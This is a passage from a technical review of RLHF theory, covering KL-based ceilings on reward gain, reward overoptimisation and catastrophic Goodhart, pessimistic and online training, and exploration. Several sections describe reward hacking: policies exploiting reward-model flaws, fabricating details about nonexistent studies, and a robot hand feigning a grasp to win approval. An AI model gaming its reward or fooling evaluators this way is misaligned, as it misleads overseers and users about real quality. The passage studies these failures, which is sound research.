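Best-of-16 reaches 92 per cent of the ceiling at its KL. That KL is ln 16 − 15/16, or about 1.84, so the ceiling is 1.92σ. The expected maximum of 16 draws from a Gaussian is about 1.77σ above the mean. Returns diminish quickly, since doubling this gain would take roughly 3,000 samples.

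*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves the same ceiling for any reward, Gaussian or not, whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's. The ceiling holds for every policy, so a better training algorithm can't exceed it. It also applies to the gold reward, whichever reward training optimises, as long as σ is the spread of the gold reward. If a starting model's responses to a prompt are all about equally good, reweighting them can't produce much improvement, whichever reward model is used.

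Gao and colleagues found that their proxy rewards eventually grew roughly in proportion to √KL, which is the broad shape the theory suggests, though a straight line fitted the best-of-n results poorly.

### How much the preference data can support

The ceiling σ√(2K) keeps rising as K grows, even for a reward model trained on ten comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, add a limit that depends on the data. In their model, every possible response has an independent gold reward drawn from a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Each response is suitable for a given prompt with probability p. The learner sees M comparisons, chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and then picks a suitable response. Its expected gain satisfies

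gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K part is the ceiling already derived. The proof of the other part starts from the fact that M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels carry no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The learner can therefore do no better than to pick the best suitable response among those in the data, of which there are at most 2pM on average. Let Z be the gold reward of that response relative to the mean, or zero if no suitable response is above the mean. The average of exp(tZ) is at most 1 plus the sum of the averages for the individual responses, which gives

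E[exp(tZ)] ≤ (1 + 2pM)·exp(t²σ²/2).

Taking logarithms and choosing the best t yields σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)). This matches the usual rule that the maximum of m Gaussians grows like √(2 log m).

Aouad and colleagues also show that, for large M and K, a learner can achieve a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit. The learner compares every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking, and then picks the highest-ranked suitable one. Noisy Bradley–Terry labels don't change the form of the result, because each response takes part in many comparisons and its share of wins becomes a reliable score.

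The formula implies steeply diminishing returns to data. With p = 1, the data ceiling is 4.17σ for 3,000 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, so a hundredfold increase in data raises it by 24 per cent. The formula also suggests increasing K in step with log(pM), since a smaller KL leaves information in the data unused and a larger one brings no further improvement.

To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They generated 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts and formed up to 300,000 comparisons. For each trained proxy, they tried best-of-n with n up to 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold reward at any n. They also reweighted the sampled responses with the Gibbs formula. The table gives the share of variance (R²) that different formulas explained with reweighting:

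| Proxy size and labels | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless | 0.991 | 0.988 | 0.795 | 0.564 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | 0.947 | 0.949 | 0.767 | 0.527 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | 0.953 | 0.948 | 0.734 | 0.502 |
| 4 billion, noiseless | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The predicted formula explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variance with noiseless labels and about 95 to 96 per cent with noisy ones. The results clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence for √(log M) over log M is much weaker, because √(log M) is almost a linear function of log M over the range tested, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For the smallest proxy, the two formulas fit almost equally well, with log M slightly ahead when labels were noisy. For both larger proxies, statistical tests favoured √(log M) when labels were noiseless.

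The good fit also doesn't confirm the model's mechanism. In the model, the learner has no information about responses missing from the data. Every response in the test was new, so the model, taken literally, predicts no gain. Real reward models generalise, and Aouad and colleagues treat p as a rough stand-in for that generalisation. Their larger datasets also contained more prompts, with 300 comparisons per prompt, so the curve may reflect the variety of prompts as much as the number of labels.

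The result has several other limits. The gold scores for the four prompts they examined were skewed, not Gaussian, which suggests that the formula tolerates some departure from its assumptions. They picked the best n using the gold reward, which a developer would not have. They fitted the height of the peak but did not test whether it occurs at the recommended KL. They left training a policy and using human preferences to future work.

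### Why the gold reward sometimes falls

A data ceiling implies that the gold reward will plateau, because once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), further optimisation can't raise the limit, but it doesn't imply that the gold reward will fall. The proxy in Aouad and colleagues' proof is the average gold reward given the labels, so any policy's expected gold reward equals its expected proxy reward, and raising the proxy can't lower the gold reward. The gold reward can fall only if the reward model systematically overrates the responses that optimisation finds, which is why some methods score uncertain responses pessimistically.

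Ordinary noise doesn't cause a decline either. Gao and colleagues consider a proxy equal to the gold reward plus independent Gaussian noise. The share of the proxy's gain that is real is then

Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise)).

If the noise has the same variance as the gold reward, half of the gain in the proxy is also a gain in the gold reward. Best-of-16 would raise the proxy by 2.50σ and the gold reward by 1.25σ. This share stays at one half as n grows, so the gold reward keeps rising. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that adding the same number to every reward leaves the ranking of responses unchanged, so a constant error is even less harmful than noise.

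Errors concentrated among the highest-scoring responses are different. Suppose a response's proxy reward is its rank u, and its gold reward is also u unless it belongs to the top 1 per cent. Responses in the top 1 per cent exploit a flaw in the reward model and are worth nothing. Best-of-n then gives these averages:

| Samples (n) | 1 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy reward | 0.50 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
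| Gold reward | 0.49 | 0.81 | 0.36 | 0.00 |

This reward model correctly scores 99 per cent of the starting model's responses and would do very well on a random test set. Light optimisation against it helps a great deal, but heavy optimisation destroys all the value.

Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline in their experiments to errors of roughly this kind. For example, a reward model might learn from its training data that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it has stopped helping. Mroueh shows how such errors could bend the curve. If the proxy's overestimate grows at least in proportion to KL, the upper bound on the gold reward includes a negative term whose size also grows with KL, which gives a shape like Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula. But Mroueh assumes this growth rather than deriving it from how reward models learn.

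*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes three alternatives to a rise followed by a fall: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. The shape depends on how gold reward varies along the proxy's ranking, so a developer can't predict it just from knowing that the reward model is imperfect.

### Rare, enormous errors

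The square-root ceiling depends on extreme rewards being very rare. It fails if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting model, meaning that the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that, in this case, some policies have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and a KL arbitrarily close to zero.

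The proof constructs such a policy by choosing a high threshold t and a target gain c, then raising the probability of rewards above t to c/t. This adds at least about c to the average reward. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most about (c/t)·log(1/q), where q is the original probability of exceeding t. If the reward has a heavy tail, log(1/q) grows more slowly than t, so the KL divergence shrinks to zero as t increases.

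For example, suppose the chance that the reward exceeds x is 1/x³ for x above 1. Moving 0.1 per cent of the probability to rewards above 10,000 raises the average by about 15, at a KL of 0.02 nats. With a Gaussian reward of the same standard deviation, the same gain would take 150 nats. If the rewards above 10,000 are errors, the policy is no better than the starting model, whose behaviour it matches 99.9 per cent of the time. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

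The theorem shows that such policies exist but doesn't show that training finds them. The Gibbs formula also fails for a heavy-tailed reward, because the average of exp(r/β) is infinite, so there is no normalising constant Z and no optimal policy. A model that writes responses of limited length has finitely many possible responses, so its rewards have a maximum, and the theorem is a guide to what happens when that maximum is very large.

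With light tails, optimising the proxy can still raise the gold reward. Suppose the proxy is the gold reward V plus an error X that is independent of V under the starting model. The Gibbs weight splits into exp(V/β)·exp(X/β), so the error has no effect on the distribution of V. The policy therefore reaches the same gold reward as if it had trained on V directly with the same β, and the error only adds KL divergence without improving the gold reward. Kwa and colleagues show that if V also has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise the gold reward without limit.

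They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters. The smaller model's rewards looked roughly Gaussian on random strings of tokens. The larger model's rewards looked roughly Gaussian on text from a chat model, but the result on random strings was ambiguous. An automated search for high-scoring text found nothing that would let a policy raise its average reward much at a small KL divergence. A policy that used the best example 1 per cent of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered only a tiny part of the space of possible texts, and light-tailed rewards suggest, but don't prove, that the errors are light-tailed.

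If real errors are light-tailed, catastrophic Goodhart can't explain the decline Gao and colleagues saw. Kwa and colleagues suggest the independence assumption fails instead, because features that inflate the proxy reward may also make a response worse. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF works as well as it does.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, propose replacing KL with Rényi divergence, which increases much more when a policy makes a rare response vastly more likely. In the example above, the new policy makes the highest rewards a billion times more likely. The KL is 0.02 nats, but the Rényi divergence of order 2, which is the logarithm of the average probability ratio under the new policy, is about 14 nats. They prove that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence keeps the gain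 in proxy reward finite for a wide family of heavy-tailed rewards.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter policy by raising each proxy reward to a power of up to 10 while keeping its sign. With the larger powers, the gold reward rose and then collapsed under a KL penalty, but generally levelled off under Rényi penalties. The transformation never changes which of two responses scores higher, so best-of-n would have made the same choices. The collapse therefore came from the scale of the rewards, not their ranking. The comparison somewhat favours Rényi divergence, because every penalty had the same weight and Rényi divergence of these orders is never smaller than KL. They present the heavy tails as a stress test, since open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts.

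### Plateaus and declines in recent training runs

Full training runs from 2026 show both plateaus and declines. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained policies with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters for 600 steps under a KL penalty. They averaged two larger reward models to get the gold reward and measured every reward in standard deviations. Depending on the policy and proxy, 41 to 66 per cent of the final gain in proxy reward had no counterpart in gold reward, so 34 to 59 per cent was real improvement by this measure.

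The gold reward mostly levelled off, ending at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The drop seemed to be larger with a weaker penalty: it was 0.067 in an exploratory run with β = 0.001, and no more than 0.007 with β at 0.01 or 0.05. Wang and colleagues attribute the plateau to the penalty. This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that a penalty acts like early stopping, since the gold reward will level off if the policy stops changing before further optimisation would lower it.

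In one run, the share of the reward gain not matched by real improvement rose from 7 per cent at step 50 to 39 per cent at step 600. Independent noise would have kept that share constant, so it can't account for these results. The reward model's errors accounted for more of the gain as the policy learned to exploit them.

*Rubric Dropout* (2026) reports that gold scores clearly declined during reinforcement learning with rubric rewards, which score responses against a list of criteria. In a medical task, the gold score on a separate benchmark peaked at 31.2 per cent around step 240. It then fell while the proxy kept rising to 72 per cent, leaving the policy worse at step 600 than at step 240. In a science task, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak. These rewards don't come from human comparisons, so the runs show that optimising an imperfect proxy can still cause a decline, but they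 don't measure how often this happens in preference training.

### What a gold model leaves out

All the gold rewards in these experiments came from models. This makes large, controlled studies possible but leaves out part of the problem. Gao and colleagues distinguish the gap between a reward model and its labels from the gap between those labels and what people want. Their experiments cover only the first gap. They mention an earlier experiment in which a robot hand learned to look as if it were grasping a ball, and labellers approved. A gold model trained to predict such approval would give the trick a high reward.

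Gold models are also more consistent than people. Wang and colleagues averaged two gold models that agreed on 91 per cent of response pairs, whereas InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other on 73 per cent. Wang and colleagues checked their gold reward against other language models, not people. If the proxy, gold model and judge all miss the same flaws, perhaps because they learned from similar text, the experiment will count the resulting mistakes as real improvement.

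An average gold score can also hide large changes in behaviour. In Wang and colleagues' runs, policies trained against one of the proxies invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and places in 97 to 100 per cent of test questions, up from 83 to 95 per cent before training. Policies trained against the other proxy fabricated much less but often stopped answering. In one group, correct answers to simple factual questions fell from 35 to 2 per cent. The training prompts rarely tested either behaviour, so neither caused a large drop in the average gold score.

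Gao and colleagues warn that their fitted curves may not hold for policies that can deliberately manipulate a reward model. The policies they tested were too weak to do this.

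## Does it matter which responses the preference data cover?

Bandit theory predicts that a good policy can be learned from a fixed set of comparisons only if they cover the responses that policy would choose. Experiments on language models show that the source of the training data matters, but it is less clear that coverage is the reason. Training on a model's own fresh samples beats training on a fixed dataset even when no new human judgements are added, which standard theory doesn't predict.

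### One lucky win

We can extend the earlier example, in which responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1 and 2, by adding a worse response, D, with a reward of −1. Labellers compare A with B 1,000 times, and B wins 731 times. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards for A and B differ by log(731/269), or 1.00, which matches the true difference. The labellers compare D with A only once, and D happens to win, as it would 27 per cent of the time.

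The Bradley–Terry model gives this single result a probability of σ(r(D) − r(A)). That probability is 0.73 if D's estimated reward is 1 above A's, 0.993 if it is 5 above and 0.99995 if it is 10 above. Widening this gap always improves the fit, so maximum likelihood, the usual way of fitting a reward model, pushes D's estimated reward to infinity. A policy that always picks the top-scoring response would then pick the worst of the four.

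Real reward models assign finite rewards because developers limit training and because one network scores every response, but a finite reward that is too high can still do damage. Suppose the fitted reward for D is 5, the other three rewards are correct, and the reference policy gives D a probability of 0.001, taken from A's share. The Gibbs policy then picks D 8 per cent of the time at β = 1 and 99.98 per cent of the time at β = 0.25. The KL penalty protects against errors on rare responses only while it is strong enough to outweigh them. A few more comparisons involving D would probably help, but even another million comparisons of A with B would not.

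### Discounting what the data leave uncertain

The example Zhu and colleagues use to prove that maximum likelihood can fail has the same central flaw. Each of its four responses has two relevant features, and the true reward is −1 times the first plus 0.1 times the second.

| Response | Features | True reward | Appearances in n comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 1) | −0.9 | n − 1, all against response 2 |
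| 2 | (1, 0) | −1.0 | n |
| 3 | (0, 0) | 0 | 1, against response 2 |
| 4 | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0 |

Response 2 wins its only comparison with response 3 about 27 per cent of the time. When it wins, the maximum likelihood estimate gives the first feature a positive weight, so the policy chooses response 1 or 2 and earns at least 1 less reward than it would by choosing response 4. Adding more comparisons doesn't help, because the added ones don't test the first feature.

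Zhu and colleagues' pessimistic learner keeps every set of feature weights that the data don't rule out, and judges each policy by the worst of them. With linear rewards, this amounts to taking the estimated reward and subtracting a multiple of

√((φ − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ − v)).

φ lists the response's features, v lists those of a baseline response, and the matrix Σ summarises how much the paired responses differed in each feature. The baseline is needed because comparisons show only differences in reward.

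Response 3 is the baseline. Responses 1 and 2 differ only in the second feature, so the many comparisons between them show that this feature is worth about 0.1. Response 4 differs from response 3 in the same feature, so the learner can infer that response 4 is slightly better even though it doesn't appear in the data. Responses 1 and 2 differ from the baseline in the first feature, which only one comparison tests, so the pessimistic learner applies a large deduction to both that doesn't shrink as n grows. Its loss falls in proportion to 1/√n.

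So the preference data can cover a response they do not contain, as long as they cover its features. If they could not, the theory would be irrelevant to language models, where almost every response is new.

In general, the pessimistic learner's loss is at most of order Λ√(d/n), where d is the number of features and Λ is the square-root expression above, calculated for the best policy. Only the best policy needs good coverage, because the deductions keep the learner from choosing a poorly covered policy whose reward was overestimated by chance. Zhu and colleagues also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor across all problems with the same Λ. If a dataset covers the best policy half as well, Λ doubles, and the dataset has to be four times as large to keep the same bound.

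This guarantee applies when the features are fixed and training adjusts only the last layer. If training also changes the features, Zhu and colleagues' error bound includes a term that does not vanish with more data. Their algorithm also can't run directly on a neural network. They suggest that the KL penalty in InstructGPT works partly by keeping the policy near responses that the data cover.

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, made that suggestion precise. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then exp(r/β) lies between 1 and exp(1/β), and so does the normalising constant Z. A Gibbs policy's probability for any response therefore differs from the reference policy's by a factor of at most exp(1/β). Data that cover the reference policy also cover, to some degree, every policy that the learner could end up with. Wu and colleagues prove that maximum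 likelihood without any pessimism comes within ε of the best objective value if the number of comparisons is at least proportional to

(1/β) · exp(2/β) · C · log(N)/ε,

where N is the number of candidate reward functions. C compares how often the reference policy would produce a pair of responses with how often the data contain that pair, and takes the largest such ratio. It is close to 1 for a large dataset sampled from the reference policy itself. In Zhu and colleagues' example it would be infinite, because response 4 never appears, and this definition takes no account of shared features. With a weak penalty, exp(2/β) can also be astronomically large.

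### Does pessimism work on language models?

To discount uncertain rewards, a developer needs some measure of uncertainty, and an ordinary reward model returns only a score. One common approach is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive a rule for combining their scores. They imagine an adversary who can replace the distribution p of plausible rewards with a worse one, Q, at a price of β · KL(Q ‖ p). The expected reward under the adversary's best choice, plus the price paid, is

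−β log E_p[exp(−r/β)],

which equals μ − σ²/(2β) if the plausible rewards have a Gaussian distribution with mean μ and variance σ². Earlier methods turn out to be special cases. Averaging the scores corresponds to a very large β, and taking the lowest score corresponds to a β near zero.

If eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 2 and the other two give it −2, the average is 1.2. The formula gives −0.46 at β = 1 and −1.60 at β = 0.25. The Gaussian shortcut gives −3.92 at β = 0.25, which is lower than any of the ten scores, so the shortcut can be far too pessimistic when disagreement is lopsided. Hahami and colleagues use the same β for the adversary and the KL penalty, which they say is for simplicity. This makes some sense, because a weaker penalty lets the policy move further to exploit an error. Their paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether the rule improves training.

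No rule of this kind can detect a mistake that all the reward models share, such as a common preference for long answers.

In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) tested a different measure of uncertainty with best-of-n sampling. They trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on ordinary responses from the language model. The network's prediction error is larger on unusual responses, so they subtracted it from the reward. The language model was Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the reward model came from the OpenAssistant project, and n ranged from 1 to 512. Each cell below gives the percentage of correct answers at the best n, followed by the percentage at n = 512.

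| Selection rule | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Reward minus prediction error | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |
| Lowest prediction error, no reward | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |

The small network was trained only on answers to grade-school mathematics problems like those in GSM8K. With the reward alone, accuracy on GSM8K fell almost 8 points from its peak, which matches the overoptimisation described in the previous section. With the deduction, it fell only 1.5 points. This fits the prediction that learned rewards fail on unusual responses and that discounting the rewards for those responses helps.

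In the other two columns, which cover the harder benchmarks, Yu and colleagues got the best results by ignoring the reward model and picking the most typical response. A pessimistic learner is supposed to use reward estimates where they are reliable, and these results suggest that the estimates were of little use on those problems. Picking typical responses may also have helped by favoring answers in the required format. In one of Yu and colleagues' examples, the response that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000 was wrong and ignored that format, while the most typical responses tended to follow it.

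Success here meant giving a correct answer, not one that people preferred. A learned reward should still overrate unusual responses when the goal is human preference, because the overrating comes from the reward model's errors. But picking typical responses may not help in tasks such as creative writing, where people may value an unusual answer.

### Fresh samples without fresh labels

Offline methods such as DPO train on a fixed set of comparisons. Online methods such as PPO sample new responses from the policy as it changes, which gives them an advantage if coverage limits offline training.

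*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) reviews academic, industrial and open-source comparisons of online and offline methods from 2024, and reports that online methods consistently performed better. Among these, Xu and colleagues compared PPO with offline DPO and attributed part of the difference to coverage. Song and colleagues proved that offline methods need better coverage than online ones, because a fixed dataset can't keep the policy close to the reference on responses that the dataset lacks. Tang and colleagues ruled out several other explanations for the difference and concluded that samples from the current policy are valuable in themselves.

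Yet the online methods in these experiments usually collect no new human judgements. They score the new samples with a reward model trained on the existing preference data. Swamy and colleagues point out that sampling from a policy can't create information about what people want, and that training a reward model on the preference data can only lose some of the information it contains.

They turn this into a theorem. In the Gibbs policy for a reward r, the normalising constant cancels when two responses to the same prompt are compared, which leaves

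β log(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)) − β log(π(y₂)/π₀(y₂)) = r(y₁) − r(y₂).

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference on the right, and DPO fits the expression on the left to the same data. A reward function and its Gibbs policy therefore fit the comparisons equally well. If the policy class contains exactly the Gibbs policies of the rewards in the reward class, the best-fitting policy is the Gibbs policy of the best-fitting reward. With perfect optimisation, RLHF and DPO then have the same solutions, whatever the coverage.

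When coverage is poor, many reward functions fit the preference data equally well and differ only on responses the data don't cover. The theorem shows that both methods have the same set of solutions, but it doesn't determine which of them a real training run will reach.

Swamy and colleagues then tested the prediction in a setting as close to the theorem's as they could manage. They trained Pythia models to summarise Reddit posts and used the DPO loss for both approaches, with the same settings and the same original comparisons. The reward model started from the same checkpoint as the policy and had just one extra layer. For the online version, they sampled 25 summaries of each post, ranked them with the reward model, and trained on the best and worst as a new pair. GPT-4o judged how often each model's summaries beat human-written ones. A later version of *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* gives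 these win rates:

| Training | 1.4 billion parameters | 2.8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| Offline DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| Offline DPO, two passes over the data | 52.2% | not reported |
| Online DPO, starting from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Online DPO, starting from the offline DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

Online training scored about 6 points higher than offline DPO with the same number of gradient steps and no additional human data. The theorem predicts no gain, so at least one of its assumptions must fail in a way that affects performance.

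### Why the fresh samples help

Part of the gain probably comes from better control of the distance from the reference policy, which is the mechanism in Song and colleagues' proof. Swamy and colleagues give several reasons why this can't explain all of the gain. Both of their training methods used the same penalty. Earlier researchers had added an explicit KL penalty, estimated from fresh samples, to offline DPO and found that it did not fully close the gap. Some offline methods also perform well on benchmarks without any reference policy.

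They also tested whether online training helps only because it supplies more examples. Adding prompts from the fine-tuning dataset nearly tripled the number of online pairs but hardly changed the win rate. The original human comparisons involved summaries from many different models. In another experiment, they replaced these with comparisons of the fine-tuned model's own summaries, labelled by GPT-4o. With this data, online DPO starting from the fine-tuned model did about as well as offline DPO, but online DPO starting from the offline DPO model still improved on its starting point.

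This last pattern is roughly what an explanation based on coverage would predict. The fine-tuned model's new samples resemble the summaries already in the dataset, so there is little reason to expect them to help. After offline DPO, the policy produces summaries that are rarer in the dataset, and new pairs provide information about which of those are better. The reward model still has to score those summaries correctly despite training on few like them, and coverage alone doesn't explain why it can.

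Any policy can serve as a reward model if its log-probabilities are used as scores. Swamy and colleagues compared policies used this way with ordinary reward models trained on the same data. The ordinary reward models were better at predicting held-out human choices and picked better summaries in best-of-n sampling.

Their explanation is that judging a summary is easier than writing one. If the rule for recognising a good summary is simple, a neural network can learn it from relatively few comparisons. Reinforcement learning then finds the best policy under that rule, which takes computation but no further human data. Offline DPO has to find a good policy directly among a much larger range of possibilities. One of their experiments supports this explanation: a reward model much smaller than the policy picked summaries almost as well as one of equal size, and a much larger one was not noticeably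 better.

If this explanation is right, the online advantage should disappear when judging a response is as hard as writing one. The later version of the paper reports two tests of this with the 1.4-billion-parameter model. In the first, the model wrote summaries of only two words. The win rate was 21.9 per cent after offline DPO and 23.2 per cent after a further online round, a much smaller gain than before. In the second, the reward was overlap with a hidden human-written summary, scored by an automatic measure called ROUGE-L. Judging is hard here because the reward model would need to know the hidden summary. The score was 0.354 before the online round and 0.352 after it.

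Both results fit the prediction, but neither rules out other explanations. There are far fewer two-word summaries than full-length ones, so a fixed dataset also covers them much better. In the ROUGE-L test, the reward model may have been too inaccurate to help, which would remove the online advantage under almost any explanation. All the experiments also involve one kind of task and fairly small models.

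The result on two-word summaries is still the most informative for the bandit model. Swamy and colleagues call this task bandit-like because, with a single step, the best policy follows directly from the reward through the Gibbs formula. On full-length summaries, a network must learn to apply that formula token by token. The online advantage may come from this learning problem, which standard bandit analyses leave out.

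### Choosing which comparisons to collect

The theory makes a more direct prediction about online training when people do label the new responses. New comparisons can then fill gaps in coverage, and the learner has to decide which ones to request. Zhu and colleagues suggest choosing the pairs whose feature differences are covered worst by the existing data. In their four-response example, this means comparing response 2 with response 3 again, rather than response 1 with response 2.

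Bandit algorithms often achieve something similar with an optimism bonus, which raises each response's estimated reward by an amount that grows with its uncertainty. A pessimistic learner does the reverse. Optimism makes sense when the learner can gather more data, because if an uncertain response turns out to be bad, the learner collects evidence against it and the bonus shrinks. With a fixed dataset, the learner gets no new evidence, so mistakes caused by optimism would go uncorrected.

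Wu and colleagues showed that RLHF doesn't need a bonus when the KL penalty is strong. Their learner follows the loop described in the first section, and in each round people compare one of its responses with one from the reference policy. They call this greedy sampling because the learner uses its current estimates without adjusting them for uncertainty. It still explores, since a Gibbs policy gives some probability to every response the reference policy might produce.

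Wang and colleagues give a short version of the argument for a learner that observes rewards directly, and extend it to comparisons. It has three steps:

1. The loss in round t is at most 1/β times the average squared error of the estimated reward, where the average is over responses from a policy between the current one and the best one.
2. The total squared error of the current estimate on responses from all earlier policies stays small, growing only logarithmically. Any two Gibbs policies differ by a factor of at most exp(2/β) on any response. The error in round t is therefore at most about exp(2/β)/t, up to logarithmic factors.
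3. The sum of 1/t over T rounds is about log T, so the total loss also grows only logarithmically.

Without a KL penalty, the second step fails because the best policy might always choose a response that the current policy never samples. The error on that response could then be large even if the errors on past data are small.

### How large is the constant?

The second step is the source of the guarantee's factor of exp(2/β), introduced earlier for rewards between 0 and 1. Its size depends heavily on the penalty:

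| β | 1 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exp(2/β) | 7.4 | 2,981 | 4.9 × 10⁸ | 2.4 × 10¹⁷ |

In this model, the learner can't lose more than 2 in any round. At β = 0.05, the guarantee is no better than this trivial limit until the learner has collected well over 10¹⁷ comparisons, more than a hundred billion times the size of a dataset with a million comparisons. A wider range of rewards makes the constant even larger, because the exponent is twice the range of rewards divided by β.

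Constants this large partly reflect the method of proof. Wu and colleagues also analysed preferences that don't come from a single reward, and Wang and colleagues found that the constant in that proof includes a term of (1/β³)·exp(9/β), which is about 10⁸² at β = 0.05. With a sharper analysis of the same algorithm, they reduced the term to (1/β)·exp(1/β), or about 10¹⁰. Since the algorithm didn't change, the original constant was never a good forecast of its performance.

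The worst case is also sometimes impossible. No probability exceeds 1, so a policy can't make a response more than 1/π₀(y) times as likely as under the reference policy. For response C in the earlier example, with a reference probability of 0.02, the limit is 50, however weak the penalty is. A policy can reach the exponential factor only for responses with a reference probability below exp(−1/β), which is about two in a billion at β = 0.05. Almost any particular long response is rarer than that. Whether these rare responses cause trouble in practice depends on how well the reward model generalises to them from common ones, which the worst-case bound doesn't measure.

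An optimism bonus avoids the exponential factor. Wang and colleagues show that the total loss with a bonus grows in proportion to d/β, up to logarithmic factors, and never faster than √(dT). Here d is the eluder dimension, which measures how often a model that fits all the earlier data can still mispredict the reward of a new response. Greedy sampling has the better guarantee when exp(2/β)·log T is smaller than d. If T is a million rounds, d is also a million and the remaining constants are equal, this happens when β is above about 0.18. The eluder dimension of a real reward model is unknown and may be very large, which favours greedy sampling.

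Simulations support the predicted trade-off. Wu and colleagues compared greedy sampling with optimistic methods on a problem with six responses and a penalty strength of β = 1. The methods learned at very similar rates, though greedy sampling had a slightly higher total loss. Wang and colleagues used three prompts, three responses and five candidate reward functions, with direct reward feedback, and varied β from 2 down to 0.0005. Over 5,000 rounds, greedy sampling lost much less than the optimistic method when the penalty was strong or moderate. When the penalty was very weak, greedy sampling sometimes settled on a poor response, and the optimistic method did better. These problems are too small to show how weak the penalty would have to be for optimism to do better in a language model.

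### Exploration bonuses in language models

In a small bandit problem, the learner can calculate its uncertainty about each response from the data so far. A language model's developer has to approximate that uncertainty, and a method based on a plausible approximation can fail to be optimistic at all.

One option is to favour reward functions under which the objective can reach a high value. The highest value under a reward r is β log E₀[exp(r/β)], so the developer could add a small multiple of this expression to the reward model's training objective. The expression's derivative with respect to r(y) is the Gibbs policy's probability of y, so at each training step the added term raises the estimated reward of every response in proportion to how likely the policy already is to choose it.

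At β = 1 in the three-response example, the boosts to A, B and C are in the ratio 0.44 to 0.47 to 0.09. C is the rarest response and most needs exploring, but it gets the smallest boost. Since only differences in reward affect the policy, C becomes less likely than it would have been with no bonus. With a firm upper limit on rewards, C's reward would eventually catch up once A's and B's reached the limit, but only after long training. A bonus that grows with uncertainty makes C more likely from the start.

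The uncertainty of a piece of text can be measured directly, but how well this works depends on the method's details. Yu and colleagues adapted their method from curiosity bonuses, which reward a learner for reaching situations that a small network predicts badly. They compared two targets for that network on GSM8K. With the reward model's own features as the target, accuracy at n = 512 rose from 71.2 per cent to as much as 81.0 per cent. With the features of a random network, a standard choice for curiosity bonuses, it rose only to 74.9 per cent. A more accurate predictor was not necessarily better, because it also predicted unusual responses well, so its errors no longer identified them.

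They used these errors to avoid unusual responses, but an exploration bonus would also need to recognise such responses. In 2025, Jingtong Gao and colleagues tried using curiosity as a reward in language model training, with results that Yu and colleagues describe as mixed. Yu and colleagues suspect that the novelty detector was the problem, because it was trained from scratch and did not use a pretrained model's features.

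## Why does training take off in some runs and stall in others?

Policy-gradient training strengthens a response in proportion to how often the policy already produces it. Bandit theory therefore predicts long plateaus when good responses are rare, or when the common responses get nearly the same reward. Experiments with automatically checked answers support the first prediction, and experiments with learned rewards support the second. The theory also predicts that training can make the best response rarer while the average reward rises, but the main evidence for this is a proof and a simulation with a single prompt.

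### How fast each response learns

Take one prompt and a tabular softmax policy, in which response i has its own parameter θᵢ and

π(i) = exp(θᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(θⱼ).

Raising θᵢ makes response i more likely and takes probability from the others in proportion to their shares:

∂π(i)/∂θᵢ = π(i)(1 − π(i)), and ∂π(j)/∂θᵢ = −π(i)π(j) for j ≠ i.

The average reward is J = Σⱼ π(j)r(j). Its derivative is therefore

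∂J/∂θᵢ = π(i)r(i) − π(i) Σⱼ π(j)r(j) = π(i) · (r(i) − J).

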